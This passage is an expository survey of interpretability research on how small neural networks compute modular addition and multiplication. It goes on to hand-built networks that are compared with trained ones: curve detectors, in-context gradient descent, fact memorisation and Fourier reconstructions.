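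The right answer's lead of 0.13 over its neighbours is small, and with 113 numbers on the circle it would be about 0.0015. The network therefore uses several circles, each with a different spacing. A circle of frequency k has w = 2πk/P (in radians), so the numbers go round it k times. On the clock, frequency 5 puts neighbouring numbers 150 degrees apart. The right answer still scores 1, but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores for frequencies 1 and 5 gives the right answer 2 and its neighbours 0, and no wrong answer scores more than 1.

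In the trained network, frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is 8 too high, but frequency 35 gives it −0.990. The logit for each answer c is a weighted sum of the scores from all the frequencies the network uses.

### Evidence from one network

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the network. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and shows how large each wave is. They applied it to the embedding, the table of weights that turns each input number into a list of activations. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later layers made significant use of five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the researchers called the key frequencies. The attention patterns, the neurons and the logits were periodic too.

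They then examined the map from neurons to logits, a table of weights that gives the effect of each of the 512 neurons on each of the 113 answers. If the network works as they proposed, they should be able to build this table from ten waves across the answers, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The table they rebuilt this way differed from the original by less than 0.55 per cent of the original's magnitude.

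Each pattern also picks out a weighted combination of neurons, and that combination should equal a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). To test this, they ran the network on all the pairs and measured the variance explained, which is

1 − (average squared error of the prediction) / (variance of the quantity)

The ten combinations scored between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 100 per cent and always guessing the average scores zero. A sum of cosines with only five adjustable numbers, one per key frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits across more than 1.4 million values.

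The results for single neurons were more mixed. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines of one frequency, and products of two of them, explained over 85 per cent of the variance.

Finally, they replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the five-number formula | 0.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
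| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten combinations of neurons | 5.27 |

Removing the ten combinations made the network worse than guessing at random, which is strong evidence that it depends on them. Several of the approximations did better than the network, most likely because the network follows the formula with some added noise, which the approximation drops. Still, a formula that performs better than the network is not an exact description of it. These improvements are also tiny, since a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ already means giving the right answer a probability above 99.9999 per cent.

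Four more networks with different random starting weights gave similar results. Each had three or four key frequencies, though the frequencies differed between networks.

The explanation also helped with the original puzzle of grokking. Nanda and colleagues went back through the training run and measured how well the network performed with only its key frequencies, and how well it performed without them. Performance with only the key frequencies began to improve thousands of rounds before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The general method had therefore formed gradually, and the jump came when training removed the memorised answers. This result depends only on the key frequencies, not on the parts of the account that others later revised.

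### What they read and what they fitted

Only some of this evidence comes from weights:

| Claim | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers become sines and cosines | Embedding weights | Six noticeable frequencies, five used later |
| Each attention head follows one frequency | Attention and embedding weights | 92 to 99% of variance explained |
| Neurons combine the two numbers | Neuron activations | 433 of 512 neurons above 85% |
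| Neurons jointly encode w(a + b) | Neuron activations, combined using weights | 93 to 98% |
| Neurons raise and lower the logits in waves | Neuron-to-logit weights | Residual under 0.55% |
| Logits follow cos(w(a + b − c)) | Logits | 95% |

The weights are good evidence for the first and last steps of the algorithm. For the middle step, Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but they did not derive the output from the weights and the neurons' nonlinear function, ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They did not explain why 512 ReLU neurons with these weights should produce cos(w(a + b)).

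The researchers also ignored the skip connection, which carries information around the MLP. Removing it left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss to between three and four times what it had been. They judged this acceptable because the original loss was so small.

"Fully reverse engineer" therefore meant having a complete algorithm, evidence from the weights for its first and last steps, and a close fit to the network's behaviour for the steps in between. Researchers had much less for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Still, a reader might take the phrase to mean more than this, and the later revisions mostly concern the middle steps.

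### A second algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and looked for it in networks that add modulo 59. Some were ordinary transformers, and in others the researchers fixed the attention so that every position received the same weight. Fixed attention can add the activations for a and b but cannot multiply them. These networks therefore could not run the Clock in their attention layer, yet they still reached 100 per cent accuracy.

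Adding two points on a circle and halving the result gives the point midway between them. Its coordinates are

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, which depends only on the sum. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends only on the difference. On the clock face, 0 and 1 add up to 1, and so do 10 and 3. Both pairs have their midpoint at 15 degrees, but the first midpoint is 0.97 of the way from the centre to the edge and the second is only 0.26 of the way.

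A third pair with the same answer, 6 and 7, has its midpoint at 195 degrees, on the same line but on the other side of the centre. Doubling the angle solves this problem, because 15 degrees becomes 30 and 195 becomes 390, which is 30 again. A network can double an angle approximately by using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons are enough to make an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza, because the midpoints for each answer fall in a pair of opposite slices. Its logits are

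|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness because every pair of opposite numbers on the clock has the same midpoint, the centre. The pair 1 and 7 and the pair 2 and 8 share that midpoint but need different answers. When Zhong and colleagues left a fixed-attention network with only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed at particular values of a − b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent. An ordinary transformer limited to three circles still got every answer right.

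"The Clock and the Pizza" proposed two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetry compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. It was 99 per cent in the paper's Pizza example and 33 per cent in its Clock example. Distance irrelevance is low when the logit of the right answer depends heavily on a − b. It was 0.17 for the Pizza example and 0.85 for the Clock example. When attention was changed gradually from fixed to ordinary, networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other, though some seemed to mix the two.

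This revision kept the circles, the key frequencies and the cosine of w(a + b − c). But similar networks trained on the same task could apparently compute the answer from the circles in different ways, so an explanation of one network did not necessarily hold for another. Zhong and colleagues also found that only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, across the range of widths and attention settings they tried, had circular embeddings by their criterion. They left the rest for later study.

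### How well a wrong formula can fit

Zhong and colleagues found that, for each circle in their fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits. The Clock formula, which they had already rejected for this network, explained about 75 per cent.

A high score for the wrong formula is no accident. Suppose a network's logits followed the Pizza formula exactly. The two formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which averages 2/π over all differences and has an average square of ½. The best multiple of the Clock formula would then explain

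(2/π)² / ½ = 8/π²

or about 81 per cent of the variance. Someone who had thought only of the Clock could report that figure as good support for it. Variance explained is much more informative when researchers also report the score of a rival formula. By this standard, the 95 per cent that Nanda and colleagues reported for their logits is good evidence against pure Pizza logits.

A formula's fit to the logits is weaker evidence about the mechanism that produced them. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, trained their own fixed-attention networks and fitted the Clock and Pizza formulas to the logits of one of them. The Pizza formula explained 86 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula 98 per cent, even though the network's attention could not multiply.

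They traced the surprise to small secondary waves. Most neurons respond mainly to one key frequency and weakly to double that frequency. ReLU(x) is equal to half of x plus half of |x|, and when Yip and colleagues considered only the contribution of the absolute value, the scores reversed, to 99 per cent for the Pizza and 85 per cent for the Clock. The secondary waves add a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

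When a and b are nearly opposite, the Pizza logits almost vanish, but −cos(w(a − b)) is close to 1, so this term favours the right answer where the main method fails. The combined logits look like those of a Clock. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles of double frequency in their own network but thought they contributed little to the final predictions.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

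Yip and colleagues mainly wanted to work out how the MLP computes its output. Zhong and colleagues had run every input through it and shown that it doubles the angle, but this did not explain how it does so.

Each neuron responds to a wave of one frequency, and the wave has a phase φ, meaning how far it is shifted along. With fixed attention, and leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, a neuron computes

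ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ))

and its effect on the logit of answer c is proportional to cos(wc + ψ), where ψ is an output phase stored in the weights. When Yip and colleagues plotted the two phases for each neuron, ψ was almost exactly 2φ. The phases of neurons that shared a frequency were also spread fairly evenly around the circle.

Adding up many such neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron's phase says where to measure the height of the curve, and the size of its weights sets the width of the rectangle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with a known value:

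∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

taken over a full turn. Half the angle goes in and the whole angle comes out. The doubling comes from the phases: shifting the input by some angle has the same effect as moving along the neurons by that angle, and their output phases change twice as fast.

This account let Yip and colleagues prove an error bound from the weights without running every pair of inputs. For the four key frequencies of their main network, the neurons' sum misses the integral by at most 48 to 70 per cent of its typical size. The actual error, found by trying all the inputs, was only 3 to 5 per cent. A bound below 100 per cent is still informative, because a researcher who did not understand the phases could not have obtained one with so little computation. But the proof does not account for most of the MLP's accuracy, and Yip and colleagues say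 they do not fully understand how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

They checked 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, except for neurons whose largest component was a constant. Those 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total, and for 82 per cent of these the measured errors were all below 10 per cent. The account therefore fits most of the networks and explains how an MLP can turn a midpoint into the right answer. But all the networks have fixed attention, so it does not show that the MLP in Nanda and colleagues' original network, which has ordinary attention, works the same way.

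### Sums or products?

Nanda and colleagues thought that two of the attention heads did much of the multiplying, so that products of sines and cosines reached the neurons ready-made. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found something simpler in a much larger collection of networks. Before ReLU acts, most first-layer neurons in both transformers and plain MLPs are close to

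cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

which is a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no products. In many of the settings they tried, replacing the neurons with fitted waves left the network's accuracy at 100 per cent. Products appeared mainly in the later layers of deeper transformers.

The two fits do not contradict each other as directly as they seem to, because they describe different quantities. Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons after ReLU, and McCracken and colleagues fitted them before it. A nonlinear function can create products from a sum. Squaring is the simplest example:

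(cos wa + cos wb)² = cos² wa + 2 · cos wa · cos wb + cos² wb

ReLU is nonlinear, so applying it to a sum produces product terms, as squaring does. A neuron whose output contains products may therefore have received only a sum. The revised explanation is that the network probably multiplies in the neurons rather than in the attention heads.

McCracken and colleagues also proposed a single description for all these networks, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, the remainders left when a number is divided by several smaller numbers can determine the original number. For example, 1 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. A prime such as 113 has no smaller divisors to use, so they argue that networks do something approximate instead.

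On the clock face, a group of neurons with frequency 1 might favour the answers 0, 1 and 2, which are next to each other on that circle. On the circle of frequency 5, the numbers beside 1 are 8 and 6, so another group might favour 8, 1 and 6. Only 1 is in both sets. Each extra frequency rules out more wrong answers, and McCracken and colleagues proved that a fairly small number is enough. If a network has m randomly chosen frequencies, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every other by more than δm, provided that

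m > (2 ln P − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For P = 113, with ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives m > 3.9, so four frequencies suffice. Nanda and colleagues had found between three and five. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of P, in line with the theorem. With P = 66, which is not prime, networks tended to use frequencies that matched its smaller divisors exactly.

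The new description keeps the waves and explains why a network needs only a few frequencies. It covers many networks partly because it leaves out how any particular network does the calculation, so both the Clock and the Pizza count as examples of it. A plain MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns all the possible frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why adding an embedding or another layer reduces these to a few. They also do not know how many neurons each frequency needs, and they consider knowing this necessary for a full understanding of the task.

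### The Clock and the Pizza on one disc

In December 2025, some of the same researchers returned to the claim that there are two algorithms. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025) studied all the neurons of one frequency together instead of fitting them one by one. For every pair (a, b), these neurons' values before ReLU define a point, and the points for all pairs form a shape.

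If the neurons held the sum of the angles, as the Clock requires, the shape would be a circle, with all pairs that share an answer at the same point. If they held the midpoint of a and b, it would be a filled disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that simple neurons, each a wave in a plus a wave in b, give a disc when the two waves have the same phase and a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) when the phases are unrelated. Under the theorem's assumptions, a Clock circle cannot occur.

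They then downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one labelled Clock and one labelled Pizza. Both had the disc, with two dimensions capturing more than 99 per cent of the variation in a group of neurons. The neurons of the supposed Clock also responded most strongly when a was close to b, although this dependence on a − b was meant to identify the Pizza.

The pattern held across 703 networks of each design. Networks with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention had very similar distributions of phases, although the difference was statistically clear. Networks that received a and b through separate weights, with no attention, formed a torus instead. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures, using all combinations of a, b and c for gradient symmetry rather than a random sample of 100. Neither measure always separated the two attention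 designs, although their average gradient symmetry still differed strongly.

They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". That is probably right for the pure Clock, at least in networks like theirs, but a result in their appendix qualifies the claim. With ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons carry a product term as well as the simple waves, because attention acts as a weak nonlinear step.

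A little algebra shows how one head can do both. Suppose it gives a share ½ + d of its attention to a and ½ − d to b, and write A and B for the activations it copies from them. Its output is

(½ + d)A + (½ − d)B = ½(A + B) + d(A − B)

The first term on the right is the midpoint, as in the Pizza algorithm, and it is present whether attention is fixed or ordinary. Fixed attention makes d zero, so the second term disappears. With ordinary attention, d changes with a and b, so the second term contains products, as in the Clock algorithm.

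Nanda and colleagues had measured attention of this sort, with head 0's share for a at about a half, plus or minus a wave in a and a wave in b. But the 2025 comparison did not include the original network. All the networks it compared add modulo 59, and their training settings were different too. It therefore remains uncertain how much of the original network's multiplication happens in its attention heads. Every revision of the explanation has kept the waves, the few key frequencies and a logit that peaks at the right answer, but the idea that attention adds the angles before the neurons act has not held up, at least as a general account.

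### Still "fully reverse-engineered" in 2026

Later papers still treat the task as solved. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) says that the algorithm for modular addition "has been fully reverse-engineered" and credits the two 2023 papers. Nguyen also cites the 2025 work by McCracken and colleagues, but as a framework that unifies the known algorithms, not as a correction.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, claim a "full mechanistic interpretation" of their own and say that earlier work did not fully explain how separate neurons combine into a solution. Their networks use P = 23, have no attention, and add the two inputs before a layer of 512 neurons. As in the networks of Yip and colleagues, each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase.

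To keep the algebra manageable, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring. One neuron's contribution to the logit of answer c is then proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

Only the first term in the brackets points to the right answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase φ, so they cancel when summed over many neurons whose phases are spread evenly around the circle. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among unreliable voters.

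When every frequency is present in equal strength, the logits have a tall peak at a + b, but the factor in front still adds two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For the inputs 3 and 5, the highest peak would be at 8, with smaller ones at 6 and 10. The network gives the right answer as long as the weights are large enough.

They tested the substitution by replacing ReLU with other functions in a network already trained with ReLU. The network still got every answer right with absolute value, squaring or the fourth power. With x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, no better than chance for 23 possible answers. The working functions all have an even part, one that gives the same result for x and −x, while x and x³ have none. This is good causal evidence about which property of ReLU matters, and a fit to the activations could not have provided it.

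The exact result about the peaks requires perfectly balanced phases and all the frequencies, whereas transformers with trained embeddings use only a few frequencies. So the claim of a full interpretation is reasonable for the idealised two-layer network, but less so for the transformer that started the discussion. Whether modular addition counts as solved therefore depends on which network the claim is about and whether it includes the MLP.

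### When the basis hides the pattern

Every account so far depends on describing the network in terms of waves. The set of building blocks used in such a description is called a basis, and a poor choice of basis can make an orderly network look disordered. For modular multiplication, where the network outputs the remainder after dividing a × b by P, earlier studies had found no small set of key frequencies. The networks seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a more complicated algorithm than the one for addition.

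Nguyen trained a network on multiplication modulo 113 with the same architecture and training settings as Nanda and colleagues. Nguyen used an ordinary Fourier transform to look for waves in the network's weights across the numbers in their usual order, and also looked for waves after rearranging the numbers so that multiplication turns into addition.

The rearrangement is easiest to see with P = 7. Multiplying by 3 again and again, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 7, gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. Every number from 1 to 6 is therefore a power of 3, and its exponent is called its discrete logarithm:

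| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we can add their logarithms, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up the number whose logarithm is 5. That number is 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Sums of logarithms above 5 wrap round, so this is modular addition again.

If an embedding stores one smooth wave across the logarithms, its values in order of logarithm are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. In the usual order of the numbers, they are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1. With 112 numbers the shuffling is far more thorough, and an ordinary Fourier transform spreads the wave over many frequencies.

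That is what Nguyen found in the trained network:

| Measure | Usual order | Order of discrete logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Key frequencies in the embedding | 0 | 4 |
| Gini coefficient of the frequencies | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Neurons tuned to one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The Gini coefficient is near 0 when the frequencies are similar in size and near 1 when a few dominate. A neuron counted as tuned if a single frequency held more than 85 per cent of its energy. The network is the same in both columns. In follow-up runs, networks for ten different primes each had four to seven key frequencies, and with P = 113 about 80 per cent of the random starting points led to the same mechanism.

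Nguyen ordered the numbers by their discrete logarithm, which comes from the mathematics of multiplication, not from the network. The waves are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. They would be much weaker evidence if Nguyen had searched for the order that made them clearest, since a researcher who is free to reorder the numbers might be able to make almost anything look tidy.

The evidence for the rest of the algorithm is weaker. Nguyen describes waves in the embedding and the neurons but reports no ablations. The paper relies on the Clock equations from modular addition to explain how the network combines the two numbers, but the 2025 work had already called those equations into question. The frequencies are good evidence of how the network represents the numbers, but much weaker evidence of how it multiplies them.

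Nguyen could choose the right basis because the task was known and mathematicians had long understood its structure. Researchers usually have no such guide when they study what a given part of a language model computes. If they find no simple pattern in its weights, the algorithm may be complicated, or it may be simple and they are looking at the weights in the wrong basis.

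## What a hand-built network shows about a trained one

Researchers who cannot read an algorithm off a network's weights can write down the algorithm they think it uses, set the weights of a new network by hand to carry it out, and see whether the new network works. This is a demanding test because they have to choose a value for every weight, whereas a written explanation can include steps as vague as "the neurons combine the two numbers".

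A hand-built network that works shows that the architecture can run the algorithm, but not that a trained network does so. For modular addition, someone could build both a Clock and a Pizza, and neither would reveal which method a particular trained network had learned. To get from "can" to "does", researchers have to compare the two networks. They can look for:

- Matching parts: the weights or neurons of the built network correspond to those of the trained one.
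- Matching errors: both networks fail on the same inputs, in the same way.
- Matching scaling: both improve at the same rate as they get larger.
- Successful replacement: the trained network keeps working when built parts take the place of its own.

### A curve detector written by hand

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has ten neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation. The article *Curve Detectors* reports that these neurons respond to curves of many sizes and are largely unaffected by colour, brightness and texture.

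InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every position in an image, so the weights from one neuron to another form a small grid. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the five-by-five grid of weights from a simpler curve neuron to a later one with the same orientation. The strong positive weights lay along the shape of the curve. The later neuron therefore becomes active when the earlier one detects pieces of curve in the right places.

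Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, used this kind of evidence to build a curve detector from scratch. Filters for small edges feed into neurons that detect short lines, which feed into neurons for longer lines and simple curves, which feed into the full curve neurons. Each curve neuron receives positive weights from the line neurons that match the curve's direction at each point. The neurons in a family are rotated copies of one another, so one rule can set all their weights. Olah reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The researcher set the circuit's roughly 50,000 parameters without looking at the original values.

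Cammarata and colleagues compared the two sets of neurons using artificial curves with a range of sizes and orientations. The hand-built neurons responded in roughly the same way as the trained ones.

However, drawn curves are an easy test. The hand-built circuit does not tolerate varied colours and textures as the natural neurons do, so the explanation covers the geometry of curve detection but not this tolerance. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

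*Curve Detectors* found that barely visible changes to a curve can move a natural neuron's activation by several standard deviations. A good test would be whether the hand-built neurons share this weakness. If their activations jumped on the same curves, it would be harder to attribute the resemblance to both networks being good at detecting curves. A replacement test would go further and measure how well InceptionV1 still classified photographs with the hand-built neurons in place of its own.

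The researchers read the trained network's main weights before building their own version by hand, so both the weights and the construction support the explanation. Later evidence also supports the general method. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found a similar sequence in a transformer that processes images, with colour contrasts feeding into lines, lines into curves, and curves into more complex curves.

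But the ten neurons together respond weakly to curves in some orientations. Other researchers later applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features, and found additional curve detectors that respond to those orientations. A circuit modelled on the ten neurons leaves those detectors out.

### Gradient descent inside the prompt

A language model that sees a few worked examples in its prompt can often handle a new one of the same kind, even though its weights do not change. Researchers call this in-context learning. Engineers train networks by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed that transformers do something equivalent with their activations while they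 read a prompt.

They began with a simple task. Each example has an input x, which is a list of numbers, and an answer y. A hidden list of weights w gives every answer in the prompt as y = w · x, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The network sees n examples and has to answer for a new x. If a learner starts with w at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error, it gets

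w = (η/n) · (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Its prediction for the new input is

w · x = (η/n) · [y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + … + yₙ(xₙ · x)]

An attention head can compute the same sum. In linear attention, the head multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, then adds the results. It skips the usual step of converting the matches into shares that add up to one. If the keys are the example inputs, the values are their answers and the query is the new input, this sum is the expression in square brackets. The head's weights can include the factor η/n.

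Suppose the inputs 1 and 2 have the answers 2 and 4, the new input is 3, and η is 0.4. The gradient step gives w = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the prediction is 6. The attention head computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6.

The construction shows only that an attention layer can take this step. To find out whether a trained layer takes it too, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on problems with ten examples of ten numbers each. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions were almost the same as the construction's.

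They then compared the weights. Many sets of weights are equivalent here, because doubling one part and halving another doesn't change the output. After they corrected for this, the trained weights closely matched the constructed ones. A network with weights halfway between the two performed equally well.

The trained layer and gradient descent also made the same errors. A learning rate that suits one range of inputs is wrong for another. In the example above, if the inputs and their answers are doubled, a step with the same learning rate gives w = 8 instead of 2. When the researchers changed the range of the inputs, the trained layer got worse by the same amount as gradient descent.

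For this one layer, the evidence that the trained network uses the algorithm is very strong. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains why training leads to this algorithm, by proving that the weights with the lowest possible loss on this kind of problem carry out one step of gradient descent.

The match is weaker in larger networks. Trained models with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, but for five layers they had to tune ten numbers. Even after the simple correction for scale, averaging the trained and constructed weights now increased the loss. This makes the five-layer account closer to a formula fitted to behaviour than to an algorithm found in the weights. With standard attention and layer norms,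 the resemblance was weaker still.

A trained network can use the same algorithm as a hand-built one but lay it out differently. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) examined recurrent networks, an older design that reads one item at a time and has no attention layers. These networks also learned the gradient step, but in a more compressed form than the version built by hand for them.

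Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models learn from prompts through similar mechanisms, though they expected their results to explain only part of the process. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi disputed the wider claim in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023). They objected that the small models had been trained specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models pick up this ability from ordinary text, and that the constructed weights do not resemble those of real language models. In LLaMA-7B, examples in the prompt changed the model's outputs differently from gradient descent on the same examples. The two also differed in how sensitive they were to the order of the examples. Order cannot matter in the step above because it adds the examples up.

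*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch and colleagues, 2023) raised a different problem. Untrained models, which cannot learn from prompts, scored about as well on the similarity measures that earlier work had used to support the idea that in-context learning works like gradient descent. The paper also partly defends the idea. Ordinary gradient descent lets later layers influence the changes to earlier ones, which cannot happen while a transformer reads a prompt, and a version without this influence resembled in-context learning more closely. Some related learning rule might therefore describe language models, but a closer resemblance in behaviour is much weaker evidence than the matching weights in the one-layer case.

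### Memorising pairs of tokens

Language models also store many facts that no general rule could produce. In July 2026, two researchers set a public challenge based on a small version of this kind of memorisation. A network takes two tokens and has to output the right label. The labels are random, so it can only memorise them. The challenge is to write weights that store as many of these facts as a trained network does, without using gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser.

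The network has a single layer of neurons. Each neuron adds one weight for the first token and one for the second and passes the total through ReLU, so it outputs zero unless the total is positive. Further weights connect the neurons to the labels, and the network predicts the label with the highest logit.

The researchers' own attempt stores facts as patterns of silent neurons. They assign each label a set of neurons, some of which are shared with other labels, and choose the input weights so that all of a label's neurons are silent whenever that label is correct. The weights from those neurons to the label are negative, so the correct label has a logit of exactly zero, and a wrong label has a negative logit if any of its neurons is active.

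To set the input weights of one neuron, the method lists all the facts for which that neuron must stay inactive. The tokens that occur most often in this list get a weight of −1. If a listed fact has no token with a weight of −1, both its tokens get 0. All other tokens get +1. The weights of the two tokens in any listed fact then add up to zero or less.

Suppose a neuron belongs to the label "red", and the red facts are the pairs AX, AY and BZ. Token A gets −1, B and Z get 0, and the rest get +1. Each red pair then totals 0, so the neuron is silent on all three. The pair CX totals 2, so the neuron is active and counts against red, as it should if CX has another label. AW also totals 0, so this neuron fails to rule out red, and another of red's neurons has to do it.

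The researchers measured how many facts networks of different sizes could store with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also tested a hybrid with hand-coded input weights and trained output weights.

| Network | Scaling exponent | Facts stored compared with trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1.97 | – |
| Hybrid | 2.04 | About 3.5 times fewer |
| Hand-coded | 1.93 | About 9.7 times fewer |

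The exponent describes how capacity grows with network width. Doubling the width multiplies the number of facts a network can store by about 3.9 in the trained networks and 3.8 in the hand-coded ones. This close match is unsurprising. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so any method that stores a fixed amount of information per parameter should have an exponent of about 2. The tenfold gap in capacity is more informative, because it means the trained networks use their weights far more efficiently.

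The hybrid stored far more facts than a network with random input weights and trained output weights, so the hand-coded input weights help. It also stored far more than the fully hand-coded network, so part of the shortfall comes from the output weights. When the researchers required every fact to be correct, the hybrid was still behind the trained network by a factor of about 3.5, but the fully hand-coded networks fell further behind as they grew.

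The researchers do not claim that trained networks work this way, and comparing their parts with those of the hand-built network suggests that they don't. Trained networks seem to store facts as patterns of active neurons, not silent ones. Their output weights fall into three groups instead of two, and their input weights are more spread out than the hand-coded values of −1, 0 and +1.

Storing more facts would not show that a hand-built network works like a trained one either. With one more neuron than there are input tokens, the same researchers can store the label for every possible pair perfectly. They give each first token its own neuron, and the second token determines a number in that neuron that encodes the label. The extra neuron is always on and helps turn this number back into a label. Only two neurons are active for any fact, which is so unlike a trained network that the researchers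 think the method may be no use for explaining one.

### A copy that beats its original

Researchers can also take some of the numbers for a hand-built network from a trained one. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons and no attention to add modulo 97, some of them on data with up to 30 per cent of the labels wrong. Swaroop then rebuilt each network from the main wave in each neuron's weights.

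A neuron has one set of weights for the first number, one for the second and one for the possible answers. Swaroop used a Fourier transform to find the neuron's main frequency and the phase of each set, then rebuilt the neuron from only these values. The input weights became square waves, which jump between −1 and +1, and the output weights became a cosine. Every wave had the same height, and all the biases, the constants a neuron adds to its input, became zero.

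The table gives accuracy on pairs that were not in the training data, averaged over 15 runs:

| Trained network | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, end of training | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| Correct labels, just after memorising the training pairs | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| 10% wrong labels, end of training | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 30% wrong labels, end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |

Random guessing would be right about 1 per cent of the time. The original in the last row did worse than that, while its copy was almost always right.

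Much of the copy's accuracy comes from the recipe. Swaroop also built networks with random input phases, using no information from any trained network. With 256 neurons, these reached 98.5 per cent accuracy, more than the copy in the last row. They worked because Swaroop set each output phase to the sum of the two input phases, which makes the neurons' contributions to the right answer add up.

The copies, by contrast, took all three phases from the trained network. When Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights, accuracy was about 1 per cent. The phases in the trained networks must therefore have already been close to the right relation, even in networks that gave wrong answers. This is good evidence that training had put the main parts of the algorithm into the weights before the network could generalise.

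The copy does not explain what the failing network does. The network is wrong 99.6 per cent of the time, and an explanation of it should predict those wrong answers, but the copy usually gives the right ones. Swaroop also made copies that kept the original heights and biases. At the end of training, these were about as accurate as the simpler copies, so most of the failure must come from what both kinds leave out, which is everything in the weights except each neuron's main wave. The network probably stores its memorised answers there, including the wrong ones.

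ARC's hand-built network was also more accurate than the trained one. Higher accuracy can be a warning sign when the aim is to describe a particular network, because the builder may have fixed the faults that the explanation was supposed to cover.

The procedure can also fail in the opposite direction. With tanh in place of ReLU, the trained networks were 99.6 per cent accurate, but their copies were only 0.8 per cent accurate. The output phases still followed the sum of the input phases, but in some neurons they were off by about half a turn. The copies may have failed because tanh has no even part, and He and colleagues found that this method of addition needs one. A bias can supply it, but the copies have no biases.

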